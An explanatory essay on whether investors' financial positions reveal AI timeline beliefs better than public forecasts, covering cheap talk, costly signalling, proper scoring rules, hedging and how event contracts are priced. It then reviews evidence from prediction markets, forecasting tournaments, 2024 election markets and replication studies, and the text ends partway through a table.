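# Costly signals and cheap talk about AI timelines: do financial positions tell us more than public forecasts?

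## What makes a forecast costly, and what a hedged position is

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Useful timelines give probabilities by date, such as 10% by 2028 and 50% by 2035, instead of a single year. Many concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions of AGI vary considerably, so two forecasters may name different years only because they define it differently. Research on bonds and interest rates more often concerns transformative AI, which is AI that greatly changes economic growth or human survival. AGI could exist for some years before economic growth changed much, so a forecast of AGI is not necessarily a forecast of transformative AI.

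Many people publish AI timelines, and few of them lose anything if the predicted date passes without AGI. Investors put large sums into companies whose value depends on AI. Suppose a commentator says that AGI will arrive by 2028, and a fund holds several billion dollars of AI shares. Whose belief about timelines does an outsider know better?

People usually consider a fund's stake more informative than a commentator's forecast because the fund can lose money. The fund's managers probably do expect the shares to pay off somehow, but that could happen with AGI in 2028, with AGI in 2045, or with no AGI and a lot of useful software. The commentator's forecast names a year. Whether a stake reveals a belief, and which belief, depends on how the cost of the stake varies with what the holder thinks. Economists have had a theory of this since the 1970s.

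### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk when making it brings the speaker no direct loss, whether it is true or false. Such talk can still be informative. Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk* that listeners act on what they hear, and that those actions can help or hurt the speaker. In their example, a company must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be bored in the easy job when her ability is high and overwhelmed in the demanding job when it is low, she has every reason to describe her ability truthfully, and the company can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so much better that she wants it whatever her ability, she will claim high ability either way, and the company will learn nothing from her claim.

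Most people who talk about AI fall somewhere between those cases. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modelled a speaker who knows more than the listener and has somewhat different interests. In equilibrium, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in, but can convey more information when the two parties' interests are closer.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Wolitzky (2024), works through an example that shows how quickly cheap talk loses detail. In a version about AI timelines, AGI will arrive at some point in the next 20 years, every date looks equally likely to the listener, and an insider knows the true date. The listener wants to believe the truth, but the insider, perhaps because they are raising money, wants the listener to believe a date two years too early. Each person's loss is proportional to the square of the gap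 between the date the listener believes and the date that person wants the listener to believe. The insider can't credibly communicate an exact date, because an insider who knew the answer was ten years would say "eight", the listener would learn to add two years, the insider would then say "six", and so on.

The insider can still credibly say only whether the date is "within 14 years" or "later than that". A listener who hears "within 14 years" guesses 7 years, the middle of that range, and one who hears "later" guesses 17. An insider who knows the answer is 14 would like the listener to think 12, which is five years from either guess, and so doesn't care which message to send. Insiders with nearer dates prefer to say "within 14 years", and those with more distant dates prefer "later", so each message is believable. If the insider wanted to shift the listener by five years or more, nothing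 the insider said would be informative.

Real talk probably does better than that. Farrell and Rabin remark that people lie less than game theory suggests they should. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk and verifiable claims as the two ends of a range, and a forecaster with a career to protect falls somewhere inside it. There is also a curious result, which Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, about a seller with two goods who only wants to make a sale. The seller can't credibly say that both goods are excellent but can credibly say which is better, since either answer serves equally well. In the example this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. By the same logic the head of an AI company who always wants investors excited might be worth hearing on whether AI will automate programming before laboratory work, and not worth much on how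 soon. (Wolitzky doubts how robust the result is: a slight private preference for selling one good could swamp it.)

### Costly signals

Instead of trusting what people say, we can watch what they do at their own expense. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the standard account, which includes a condition that arguments about "skin in the game" often omit.

Spence's model has two kinds of workers, worth 1 and 2 to an employer who cannot tell them apart. Education doesn't change what they are worth, but y units of it cost the better workers y/2 and the weaker workers y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y\* units of education and 1 to everyone else. The weaker workers are better off without the education if 1 > 2 − y\*, or y\* > 1. The better workers are better off getting it if 2 − y\*/2 > 1, or y\* < 2. If y\* is 1.5, the better workers get the education and net 1.25, while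 the weaker workers would net only 0.5 by copying them, so the employer can infer ability from education.

If education costs y for everybody, either all the workers get the diploma or none do, and employers learn nothing from it, however expensive it is. The cost of the signal must therefore fall as the hidden quality rises, a condition Spence discusses under the heading "A Critical Assumption". *Signaling Games*, a survey of the field by Sobel (2007), gives the general version, the single-crossing condition, which ensures that "higher" types find a higher signal more worthwhile than lower types do. Economists call the outcome a separating equilibrium when senders with different information choose different signals, and a pooling equilibrium when they all send the same one, which leaves the receiver knowing no more than before.

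With AI timelines, the hidden quality is a person's belief about when AGI will arrive. Take a bet of $1,000 at even odds that it will arrive by the end of 2028. Someone who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain $400 by taking the "yes" side, while someone who puts it at 10% expects to lose $800. Because the "yes" side is costly only for people who think AGI is unlikely by then, seeing someone take it to make money tells an outsider something about when that person expects AGI.

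A billion dollars of AI shares can fail the same test. An investor who gives AGI by 2028 a 70% chance might buy them, but so might one who gives it 10% and expects a decade of heavy spending on chips and data centres. Both expect a profit and neither finds the purchase costlier than the other does, so they pool, and the purchase doesn't show which forecast the buyer holds. The size of the holding shows how sure the investor is about the shares, but the $1,000 bet is better evidence of beliefs about the date. The same caution applies to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund known for its founder's short timelines.

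It doesn't matter much whether the investor means to signal anything. Spence notes that a student may buy education because it pays, without thinking of it as a signal. An investor who trades quietly for profit has no audience to mislead, which is an advantage over a public forecaster. But she also has no reason to choose the trade that would make her timeline clear to others.

Policy writers use "costly signal" more loosely. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applies it to statements or actions that will cause the sender to lose money, reputation or political support if they back down. Examples are a government's public commitment to test AI models and a company's sunk investment in testing facilities. This definition fits promises and threats well but forecasts badly, because someone who wrongly predicted AGI in 2028 has broken no promise, and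 a company's sunk investment shows that it meant to do something but not when it expected AGI.

### Scoring rules

A bet at even odds shows only whether someone puts the probability above or below 50%. To learn the exact probability, a patron can base the forecaster's pay on a scoring rule, a formula that grades the stated probability once the outcome is known. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if no other report does as well. Economists call a payment scheme with this property incentive-compatible.

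Some scoring rules that look sensible reward forecasters for overstating their certainty. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a weather forecaster who gives a probability p of rain, then earns p if it rains and 1 − p if it stays dry. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 20% expects to earn 0.68 by saying 20% and 0.80 by saying 0%.

The Brier score avoids this by squaring the error. It is named after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau, who wrote *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. According to the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, the score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all forecasts, so lower is better.

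Take a forecaster who privately gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance. If she says 20%, she expects a penalty of

0.2 × (1 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.128 + 0.032 = 0.16.

If she says 60%, because a bolder number gets more attention, she expects

0.2 × (1 − 0.6)² + 0.8 × (0 − 0.6)² = 0.032 + 0.288 = 0.32.

In general, with a belief p and a report r:

expected penalty = p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = r² − 2pr + p

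= (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can't change p(1 − p), which comes from her own uncertainty. The other term is zero only when r = p, so she does best by reporting her true probability. Any other report adds (r − p)² to her expected penalty.

Because the expected penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, it does little to discourage small ones. Exaggerating by 40 percentage points adds 0.16 to a forecaster's expected penalty, but exaggerating by 5 adds only 0.0025. If a full point of penalty costs her $100, exaggerating by 5 percentage points costs her 25 cents on average, and almost any outside motive will outweigh that.

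The proof also assumes that the forecaster cares only about her average payment. Liu and Saona (2026), in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*, show how risk aversion can change her report. Suppose an analyst believes that a project has a 75% chance of success and earns $100 minus 100 times the squared error. Reporting 75% earns her $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, or $81.25 on average. Reporting 50% earns her $75 either way. A sufficiently risk-averse analyst will choose the certain $75, so the patron will record 50% instead of her true belief. A patron who knows how risk-averse she is can adjust the payments to correct for this. One who doesn't can still recover exact probabilities, as Liu and Saona note, by paying her in chances to win a fixed prize.

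Bias from stakes that the forecaster already holds is harder to correct. *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* shows that the probabilities experts state can depend on what else they stand to gain or lose from the event, as well as on their payment for the forecast. In *Eliciting Beliefs*, Armantier and Treich (2013) combined theory with experiments in which some subjects had a financial stake in the event or could offset their prediction with a further action. They found complex distortions in the reports and concluded that proper scoring rules may fail to recover true beliefs in ordinary economic settings. In a laboratory, the experimenter can reduce the problem by paying for only one task, chosen at random, a remedy that *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) relies on. This method cannot remove the stake a forecaster has through her salary or her shares in her employer.

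### Two meanings of "hedged"

Financial positions have the same trouble with outside stakes, and the word "hedged" hides it, because people use the word for two quite different things. (Forecasting researchers have a further use of their own. For *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026), a forecaster hedges by reporting something other than her belief to improve her expected score, which is exactly what a proper rule prevents.)

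A hedged position is sometimes a set of offsetting trades that isolates one view. Suppose an investor thinks chip makers will do better than the rest of the market but has no opinion about the economy. She buys $1 million of chip shares and sells short $1 million of a broad share index, which means she borrows the index shares, sells them, and must buy them back later. Her profit now depends only on how chip shares perform relative to the index. If a recession lowers the index by 30% and chip shares by 22%, she loses $220,000 on the chip shares, gains $300,000 on the short sale, and comes out $80,000 ahead. An outsider can learn more from this pair of trades than from the chip shares alone, because the short sale removes the most common other reason for owning them, a hope that shares in general will rise. Her view is still about chip makers' profits, though, and only indirectly about AGI.

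At other times a hedge is insurance against a loss the holder would suffer elsewhere. People who insure a house against fire don't expect a fire. They buy the policy because a fire would leave them badly in need of money, so an observer who treated the premium as a forecast would overestimate how likely they think a fire is.

A position bought as insurance can suggest the opposite of what its holder believes. Consider an employee at an AI lab who holds $4 million of the lab's shares and cannot sell them yet. She buys put options on chip makers, which give her the right to sell their shares at a fixed price and so gain value when those shares fall. Suppose a slump takes 40% off the value of every AI company. Her lab shares lose $1.6 million, her puts pay, say, $500,000, and she is still down $1.1 million. The puts reduce her risk, but she remains heavily invested in AI's success. Someone who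 saw only the puts would conclude that she expects AI to disappoint, when she may well think AGI is two years away.

A hedged position can also make an investor look more confident in rapid AI progress than he is. A paralegal might put his savings into AI shares in case software takes his job. If AI advances quickly, the shares rise as his wages stop. If it stalls, he loses money on the shares but keeps his wages. He may think there is only a 10% chance that software will take his job, and hope it doesn't happen.

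*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models share prices on the assumption that investors have the paralegal's motive. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, wrote the specification, and AI agents produced most of the paper.) In the model, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes a quarter less. Households want to insure themselves by owning the private companies that gain most, but founders and early investors hold those, so households buy listed AI shares instead. Even with only a 1% chance of the leap in each period, AI shares cost roughly twice as much per dollar of dividends as other shares. The model doesn't measure what moved actual AI share prices, but it shows that they can be high even if nobody thinks the leap is likely.

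### What goes into a price

The price of a claim on a future event depends on how probable the event is, how long the buyer must wait for the money, and how much a dollar will be worth to the buyer if the event happens. A small example shows how far the last two can move the price from the probability.

An event contract might pay $1 four years from now if AGI, on some agreed definition, has arrived by then, and nothing otherwise. At an interest rate of 4%, a guaranteed dollar in four years is worth 1/1.04⁴, or 85.5 cents, today. If all the traders think the chance of AGI by then is 20%, and a dollar is worth the same to them with or without AGI, the contract costs 0.2 × 85.5 = 17.1 cents. The price is below 20 cents only because the payout is four years away. A contract with the same 20% chance of paying $1 in 20 years would cost 9.1 cents.

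Now let the traders resemble the paralegal, so that a dollar is worth twice as much to them if AGI has arrived. They give the AGI outcome double weight: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, against 0.8 × 1 for the other outcome. AGI's share of the total is 0.4/1.2, or one third, and the price rises to 28.5 cents. (A forecaster in the same situation, paid a small sum by the Brier rule, would do best to report 33% while believing 20%.) If AGI instead makes the traders so rich that a dollar is worth only half as much, the share falls to 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, and the price to 9.5 cents. Writing D for today's price of a certain dollar, p for the probability, and m for the worth of a dollar if the event happens relative to its worth if it doesn't:

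price = D × pm / (pm + 1 − p).

An outsider has to run this backwards, from the price to the belief, usually without knowing m.

| Worth of a dollar with AGI, relative to without | Price if traders believe 20% | Belief behind a price of 17.1 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 9.5 cents | 33% |
| The same | 17.1 cents | 20% |
| Twice | 28.5 cents | 11% |

To get the traders' probability from a contract's price, you have to correct for interest and for the worth of a dollar after AGI. Market commentators usually make neither correction, and would read a price of 17.1 cents as an "implied probability" of 17%. Correcting for interest is easy, since anyone can look up the rate. The worth of a dollar after AGI is a matter of judgement, and the plausible range is wide. In Chen's calibration, a dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to the household after the leap, so the same price would imply that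 traders put the probability at only 7%. If AI kills everyone, a dollar is worth nothing, so a contract on that event should trade at zero however likely traders think it is. Likewise, the premium on AI companies' shares in Chen's model shrinks as extinction becomes a more likely result of the leap, since nobody would be left to collect the dividends.

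## Does paying forecasters make them more accurate?

A good scoring rule rewards forecasters for saying what they believe, but an honest forecast can still be wrong. People who want AI forecasts backed by money usually hope the money will also make them more accurate. It might make forecasters work harder, or stop them from giving answers they don't believe. It might also change whose opinions count, since people who know little may stay out of a market and people who feel sure may bet more.

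Most of the research compares whole systems, such as a betting exchange and a free game, so it does not separate these effects. The comparisons still give a rough idea of how much financial incentives improve accuracy, and the improvement is smaller than many economists assumed.

### Real money against play money

*Prediction Markets* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004), the best-known test, followed 208 National Football League games on two websites over 14 weeks of the 2003–04 season. On TradeSports, an Irish betting exchange, people traded with their own money, and the average contract drew $7,530 in trades. NewsFutures gave its traders play money, which the richest could spend at monthly auctions on prizes worth a few hundred dollars. Both sites offered contracts worth 100 if a team won and nothing if it lost, so the researchers treated the last price before noon on game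 day as the team's probability of winning.

The two sites did about equally well. The favourite on TradeSports won 135 of the games, and the favourite on NewsFutures won 139. On average, the losing team's price implied a 43.9% chance of winning on TradeSports and 43.6% on NewsFutures. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in an online contest in which 1,947 people stated probabilities and earned points under a proper scoring rule. After 14 weeks, NewsFutures ranked 11th and TradeSports 12th. The average of all the contestants' forecasts ranked 39th, ahead of nearly every individual but behind both markets.

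This is weaker evidence against real money than it first appears, because the two sites' prices were too close for the study to show which site was more accurate. They differed by only 3.4 percentage points on average. Even if one site had been exactly right about every team's chances, the other's expected squared error would have been only about 0.002 worse, on a total of roughly 0.22, and 208 games are far too few to detect that difference.

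They may have agreed because football fans are so well informed. Newspapers and sports channels pick over every team, and large betting markets already reward anyone who finds out something new. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues make this point themselves, although they doubt that both sites simply copied the bookmakers' odds. They also calculated what a trader could have earned on each site by trusting the other's prices. Both strategies made money on paper, so the best forecast probably lay somewhere between the two. (The lead author was chief executive of NewsFutures, and another author ran the contest.)

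Even a crude forecast of a football game is hard to beat by much. In *Prediction Without Markets*, Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010) asked 100 people a week, recruited on a website for small online jobs, how likely one team was to beat another. The researchers paid three cents an answer, whether or not it was right, and averaged the answers of people who called themselves confident. The typical error (root mean squared) of these averages was 0.47, compared with 0.46 for the Las Vegas betting market and 0.49 for a rule that gave every home team a 58% chance of winning.

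The three-cent poll was less well calibrated than the Las Vegas market. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The poll's probabilities were off by about 10 percentage points on this test, and the market's by 2. Some of that gap probably comes from the poll's smaller sample, which covered only one season. But the poll separated likely winners from likely losers about as well as the market did, even though it didn't reward respondents for being right.

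Money seems to matter more outside sport. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026), a study of play-money markets on whether people will achieve their own goals, cites earlier research in which real money improved accuracy for other kinds of events. That makes sense if money mainly rewards people for finding unpublished information. The date of AGI is more like those events than like a football game, because the relevant statistics aren't routinely published.

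More recent evidence on politics and economics favours play money, but it comes from a company that runs play-money markets. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reviews 1,141 Hypermind markets from 2014 to 2026. Hypermind traders start with equal amounts of play money and get no refills, and the best share a few thousand euros in prizes each year. Halfway through each market's life, Hypermind's average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.119, against 0.165 for Polymarket and 0.199 for Kalshi, the largest real-money prediction markets. When Servan-Schreiber reweighted those two to match Hypermind's mix of topics, Polymarket's score improved to 0.155 and Kalshi's to 0.151.

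However, the platforms rarely listed the same questions, and the samples of Polymarket and Kalshi markets were small, at 259 and 183. Hypermind's whole lead could be due to somewhat easier questions. Servan-Schreiber claims only that the three are about equally accurate, which seems fair.

### Markets against people who state a probability

If stakes make forecasts more accurate, a market should beat a group of people who are simply asked what they think. The largest experiments on this took place during a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The questions were about world events, such as whether India or Brazil would become a permanent member of the UN Security Council by a certain date. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project at the University of Pennsylvania, used the tournament to run its own experiments.

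The experiments randomly assigned some volunteers to prediction markets and others to prediction polls. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities and receive Brier scores, and the organisers combine their answers. The market traders used play money, and active forecasters in every group received the same gift certificates, worth $150 to $250 a season. The experiments therefore compare betting with scored statements, but don't test whether paying cash makes forecasters more accurate.

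*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) compares prediction markets with polls, using forecasts from more than 2,400 participants on 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the poll answers. But when the researchers combined the answers more carefully, polls in which forecasters worked in teams beat the market. Atanasov put the reduction in error at 10–20% in *The Best Bet in Crowd Prediction*, published in Scientific American.

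The careful method has three steps. The first drops old answers, because people don't always update when the news changes. The second gives more weight to people who scored well on past questions. In the tournament's last season, the most accurate forecaster in the ordinary team polls got about 16 times as much weight as the median one. Atanasov told Penn Today, in *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, that markets do something similar through earnings, since successful traders have more to bet with.

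Finally, the researchers pushed the average away from 50%, which they call extremizing. Each forecaster has only part of the evidence and so tends to stay nearer 50% than someone who had all of it. Averaging keeps everyone's caution without adding up what they know. If p is the average and a is a number above 1, the corrected forecast is

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ).

With a = 2, an average of 70% becomes 84%.

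In the tournament's third year, the Good Judgment Project compared bets with stated probabilities from the same people, looking at the same prices. Its 535 market traders had to state a probability before placing each order. Over 113 questions, the market price had a Brier score of 0.227. (The tournament scored forecasts from 0 to 2, so its numbers are about twice as large as those above.) A simple average of the stated probabilities scored 0.283, clearly worse. Keeping only the most recent fifth of the answers improved this to 0.249, weighting by past accuracy to 0.217, and extremizing to 0.210.

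The combined statements' final lead over the market was too small to be statistically significant. But the average of the market price and the combined statements was significantly more accurate than the price alone, so the traders' statements contained information that their bets left out. This counts against ignoring what people say and looking only at what they do with their money, at least where they have no reason to lie.

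The choice of forecasters mattered more than the choice of system. After each season, the project named the top 2% of its forecasters "superforecasters". *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) compared them with everyone else on 136 questions in the final season.

| Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) | Prediction market | Team prediction poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters (404 in the market, 430 in the poll) | 0.215 | 0.203 |
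| Superforecasters (122 in the market, 139 in the poll) | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters cut the error by about a fifth, even though there were only a third as many of them. The difference between markets and polls was not statistically significant. More than half of the gap between the superforecasters' market and their poll disappeared when the researchers also extremized the market's prices, moving them closer to 0 or 1.

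The polls seem to have beaten the markets more clearly in 2017 because of the type of market used. In the earlier market, each trade needed another trader to take the other side, so prices were out of date on questions that interested few people. The final season's market had an automated dealer that always quoted a price. When the project randomly assigned traders to one type or the other, the markets with the dealer had 14% lower error.

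None of this settles whether large sums of real money would have put the markets ahead, as Atanasov acknowledged in Scientific American. Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions, has since compared them with real-money prices in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*. The superforecasters averaged a Brier score of 0.135 on central banks' interest-rate decisions, against 0.159 for Polymarket. The comparison covers 1,756 daily forecasts, but many of them concern the same few meetings, so it provides much less independent evidence than 1,756 separate questions would.

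### The 2024 US election

Election markets attract more money than any of these experiments could offer. In *Prediction Markets?*, Joshua Clinton and TzuFeng Huang of Vanderbilt University studied over $2 billion in transactions across more than 2,500 political markets in the last five weeks of the 2024 US campaign. On the eve of the election, 93% of the markets on PredictIt pointed to the right outcome, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. PredictIt, the most accurate of the three, had the smallest stakes. It limited each trader to $850 per contract, while Polymarket let people bet almost as much as they liked.

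Part of the difference came from which contracts the sites listed. According to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025), Kalshi and especially Polymarket had many contracts on things like the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word, and prices on these were the least accurate. Once Clinton and Huang allowed for the type of contract, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly, but PredictIt was still more accurate. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than markets with less.

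In DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?*, a Kalshi spokesman said that the study should have measured calibration instead, and that Kalshi is almost perfect by that standard. He has a point, because an event priced at 55% should fail to happen 45% of the time, so a site that lists many close calls will get a lot of them "wrong" even if its probabilities are perfect. But calibration can also make a site look better than it is. In the data Servan-Schreiber used, 88% of Kalshi's markets had prices between 45% and 50% at their midpoint. Many were short-term contracts designed to be close to coin flips, which take little insight to price correctly.

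Clinton replied that accuracy wasn't really the point of the paper. He and Huang were more struck by how inconsistent the prices were. A Harris contract and a Trump contract should have cost $1 together, since one of the two was going to win, but on 62 of the last 65 days they didn't. The same contract also had different prices on different sites, and its daily price changes were only weakly related across sites. Fees and betting limits may explain some of this. Even so, traders with a great deal of money at stake failed to take easy profits for weeks in the most closely watched market of the year.

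Crane and Strumpf (2026) rank the sites in the opposite order in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, using trading records from Kalshi. In the national race, four markets without PredictIt's cap had average daily Brier scores between 0.166 and 0.185 (on the usual scale from 0 to 1). PredictIt scored 0.219, and three well-known poll-based forecasting models scored between 0.241 and 0.252.

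However, the national race had only one result. A forecaster who said 59% for Trump every day would have scored about 0.17, and one who said 50% would have scored 0.25, so the ranking mostly reflects who was more optimistic about Trump. Kalshi also beat the models in the seven battleground states and across nineteen Senate races. These races add somewhat to the evidence, but polls tend to miss in the same direction in many states at once, so the 26 results are far from independent. Kalshi did worse than the FiveThirtyEight model in 24 House districts, where traders had spent little money (less than $250,000 in total). It scored 0.241 and the model scored 0.192.

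Neither study isolates the effect of stakes, because the sites differed in their users, rules and questions as well as in how much people could bet.

### What money changes

The best evidence that payment changes answers comes from surveys about facts. Democrats and Republicans often disagree about facts that anyone can look up, such as whether unemployment rose under a given president. In 2015 John Bullock and colleagues reported that small payments for correct answers shrank this gap by more than half. When they also paid people a smaller amount for saying they didn't know, the gap shrank by about 80%. Apparently many people had given answers that favored their party even though they knew or suspected those answers were wrong.

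Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna found much the same that year with questions about the economy. They also found that simply asking people to answer accurately, without paying them, narrowed the gap. Some public talk about AI timelines is probably cheering of this kind, for or against a company, and a bet would discourage it. Asking for a sober probability might discourage some of it without any payment.

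An expert who has published a forecast may also misreport her beliefs by sticking to it after seeing contrary evidence, because revising it would make the first forecast look careless. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) shows in a model that rewarding a correct final forecast can weaken this temptation, provided that the new evidence is the better guide. The result is theoretical, so we can't use it to estimate how large the reward would have to be.

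Paying for answers can also backfire. One remedy for risk aversion, as Liu and Saona noted, is to pay forecasters in chances to win a fixed prize. David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson tested a rule of this kind in experiments published in 2022. They told people the true odds of an event and then asked for its probability, so any other answer was a misreport. When they explained the payments in full, more than 40% of the reports were false, mostly because people moved their answers towards 50%. People were more truthful when the researchers left out the numerical details of the payments. A rule that makes honesty optimal in theory may not produce honest answers from people who misunderstand it.

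In markets, money seems mainly to affect how much each person's opinion counts. Crane and Strumpf could see how often each Kalshi trader traded and how that trader's home area voted. People who made a single trade put 73% of their money on Harris and had the worst returns of any group. Traders with more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume, and their bets were unrelated to the politics of their neighbourhoods. On PredictIt in 2016, under the $850 limit, bets were more closely related to traders' politics, with registered Democrats placing 36% of their shares on Trump and registered Republicans 58%. Without a tight limit, people who trade for profit can outweigh people who bet on the candidate they like.

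That is good evidence that the heavy traders weren't betting out of support for a candidate, and weaker evidence that they were skilled. The most active had the highest returns, but they had also leaned towards Trump, who won the election.

Informed traders may also prefer sites that let them bet more. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) examined which of nine betting platforms moved first during the 2024 campaign and credited Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair with nearly 85% of the new information that reached prices. This is compatible with Clinton and Huang's results, since a site's prices can move first and still overreact, or be inaccurate for its more unusual contracts.

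Giving more weight to bigger bets has a drawback, because the size of a bet depends on wealth and nerve as well as knowledge. DL News describes a French trader, known as Théo, who had $42 million in bets on a Republican victory in 2024 and at one point held more than a fifth of Polymarket's "yes" shares on Trump. Théo was right, but a rich trader with a bad theory could have moved the price just as far. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues point out that people in a play-money market can only get rich by predicting well. Atanasov also found that traders often misjudge when to bet heavily, which adds noise to prices.

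Profits are a rather poor guide to skill. Among ordinary forecasters in the IARPA tournament, rank by Brier score in one season correlated at 0.38 with rank in the next. For traders ranked by earnings, the correlation was only 0.20. One large, lucky bet can put a trader at the top of the earnings ranking, but one lucky forecast can't do the same when scores are averaged over a hundred questions.

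The evidence that money makes people try harder is thin. Real money's advantage outside sport fits the idea, but people who choose to bet real money may know more to begin with. The volunteers in the tournament worked hard for a flat gift certificate, a place on a leaderboard and the chance to become superforecasters. None of these studies gave similar people the same hard questions while offering some of them large cash stakes and the rest only a public score. Until one does, it is reasonable to think that a public score provides most of the benefits of money, by giving people a reason to be careful and honest and by showing whom to listen to.

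A public score only works if the questions get answered, though. Half of the tournament's questions closed within 82 days, so forecasters soon found out how good they were. Someone who predicts that AGI will arrive in 2035 may wait nine years for a score, or for the money if they bet on it. Until then, their record on shorter-term questions about AI is probably the most useful thing to know about them.

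## When market prices have beaten expert surveys

Most of the forecasters in those tournaments were interested amateurs. Surveys about AI usually go to people who work in the field, so it matters more whether prices have beaten experts on questions in their own speciality. Studies in psychology and economics have produced results on this, and economists like to tell a relevant story about the hydrogen bomb.

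### The hydrogen bomb's fuel

In the early 1950s Armen Alchian was an economist at RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. He wanted to know which metal was essential to the new hydrogen bomb, and RAND's physicists wouldn't tell him. As Newhard (2014) recounts in *The stock market speaks*, Alchian suspected lithium, beryllium, thorium or thallium. He looked up the producers of each in a government yearbook and asked a stockbroker for their share prices. The Lithium Corporation of America's shares had risen far more than the rest. When he circulated a memo about this, the head of RAND told him to suppress it.

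Lithium was the right answer. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded its first bomb fuelled by a solid lithium compound. The explosion was two and a half times as powerful as expected.

The memo is lost, so Newhard rebuilt the study from old copies of the Wall Street Journal. Lithium Corporation's shares cost $5.125 at the end of 1953, $8.875 on the last trading day before the test, and $13.125 three weeks after it. By the end of 1954 they cost $28.75, a gain of 461% for the year. The three companies Newhard used for comparison gained between 61% and 64%.

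Those prices fit the general idea better than they fit Alchian's own account. He remembered the shares climbing from $2 or $3 in August to about $13 in December, before the test. They actually fell to $3.50 in September 1953, ended the year slightly below where they had started it, and didn't reach $13 until after the test.

In *Explosive returns*, Struby (2024) tested whether a smaller rise in late 1953 was unusual compared with the stock's earlier behaviour. The rise was statistically significant from mid-November to mid-December, but the result is fragile. In weekly data, only one week remains significant after adjusting for the rise in the whole stock market. If the baseline also includes the rest of 1954, when the shares were much more volatile, nothing is significant until the end of March.

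Investors also had ordinary reasons to buy. On 30 November 1953 the company reported nine-month profits of $113,071, up from $16,446 a year earlier, and makers of grease and ceramics wanted more lithium than the industry could supply. The secret was also not very well kept. Newhard's timeline includes a Wall Street Journal article of 28 January 1954, a month before the test, that told readers as much as Alchian had worked out. It described lithium as the key to a new hydrogen bomb that was simpler and cheaper than earlier ones.

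If he wrote the memo early in January, as he recalled, he still identified lithium first. But his task was much easier because he had only four candidates and because lithium had a small listed producer that sold little else. (DuPont and Westinghouse also handled metals of this kind, but they were so large and diversified that their shares would hardly have moved.) The prices helped him choose among the metals but gave him no information about the date of the test.

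The case also doesn't show the market beating experts, because the physicists knew what they were putting in the bomb and would have done better than the stock market in any survey they were free to answer. Share prices were useful to Alchian because the people who knew wouldn't talk. Prices could be useful in the same way when AI companies keep their research secret.

### Will the experiment replicate?

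Psychologists have run a much cleaner test of markets against surveys. Published results often fail to reappear when other researchers repeat the experiment. In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) asked whether psychologists could predict which results would hold up. They first surveyed participants on the probability that each result would hold up, then gave each person $100 to trade with for two weeks. A contract paid $1 if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original.

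If a price above 50% counts as a prediction of success, the markets were right about 29 of 41 experiments, or 71%. The average survey answer was right about 23 of 40, or 58%. Giving more weight to people who rated themselves as more expert lowered the survey's accuracy to 50%.

Camerer and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science between 2010 and 2015*, repeated 21 experiments and had researchers predict the results in both a survey and prediction markets. Eight experiments failed to replicate. The Center for Open Science's *Do social science research findings published in Nature and Science replicate?* (2018) described the researchers betting in the markets as very accurate. The markets predicted 18 of the 21 results correctly, but the survey of the same researchers also predicted 18 correctly.

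*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled these two projects with two others. The survey figures include only people who also traded, so the study compares two ways of collecting forecasts from the same scientists.

| Source of the original experiments | Findings | Market right | Survey right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology journals (Dreber) | 40 | 28 | 23 |
| Economics journals | 18 | 11 | 11 |
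| Psychology, repeated in many laboratories | 24 | 18 | 16 |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer) | 21 | 18 | 18 |
| All | 103 | 75 | 68 |

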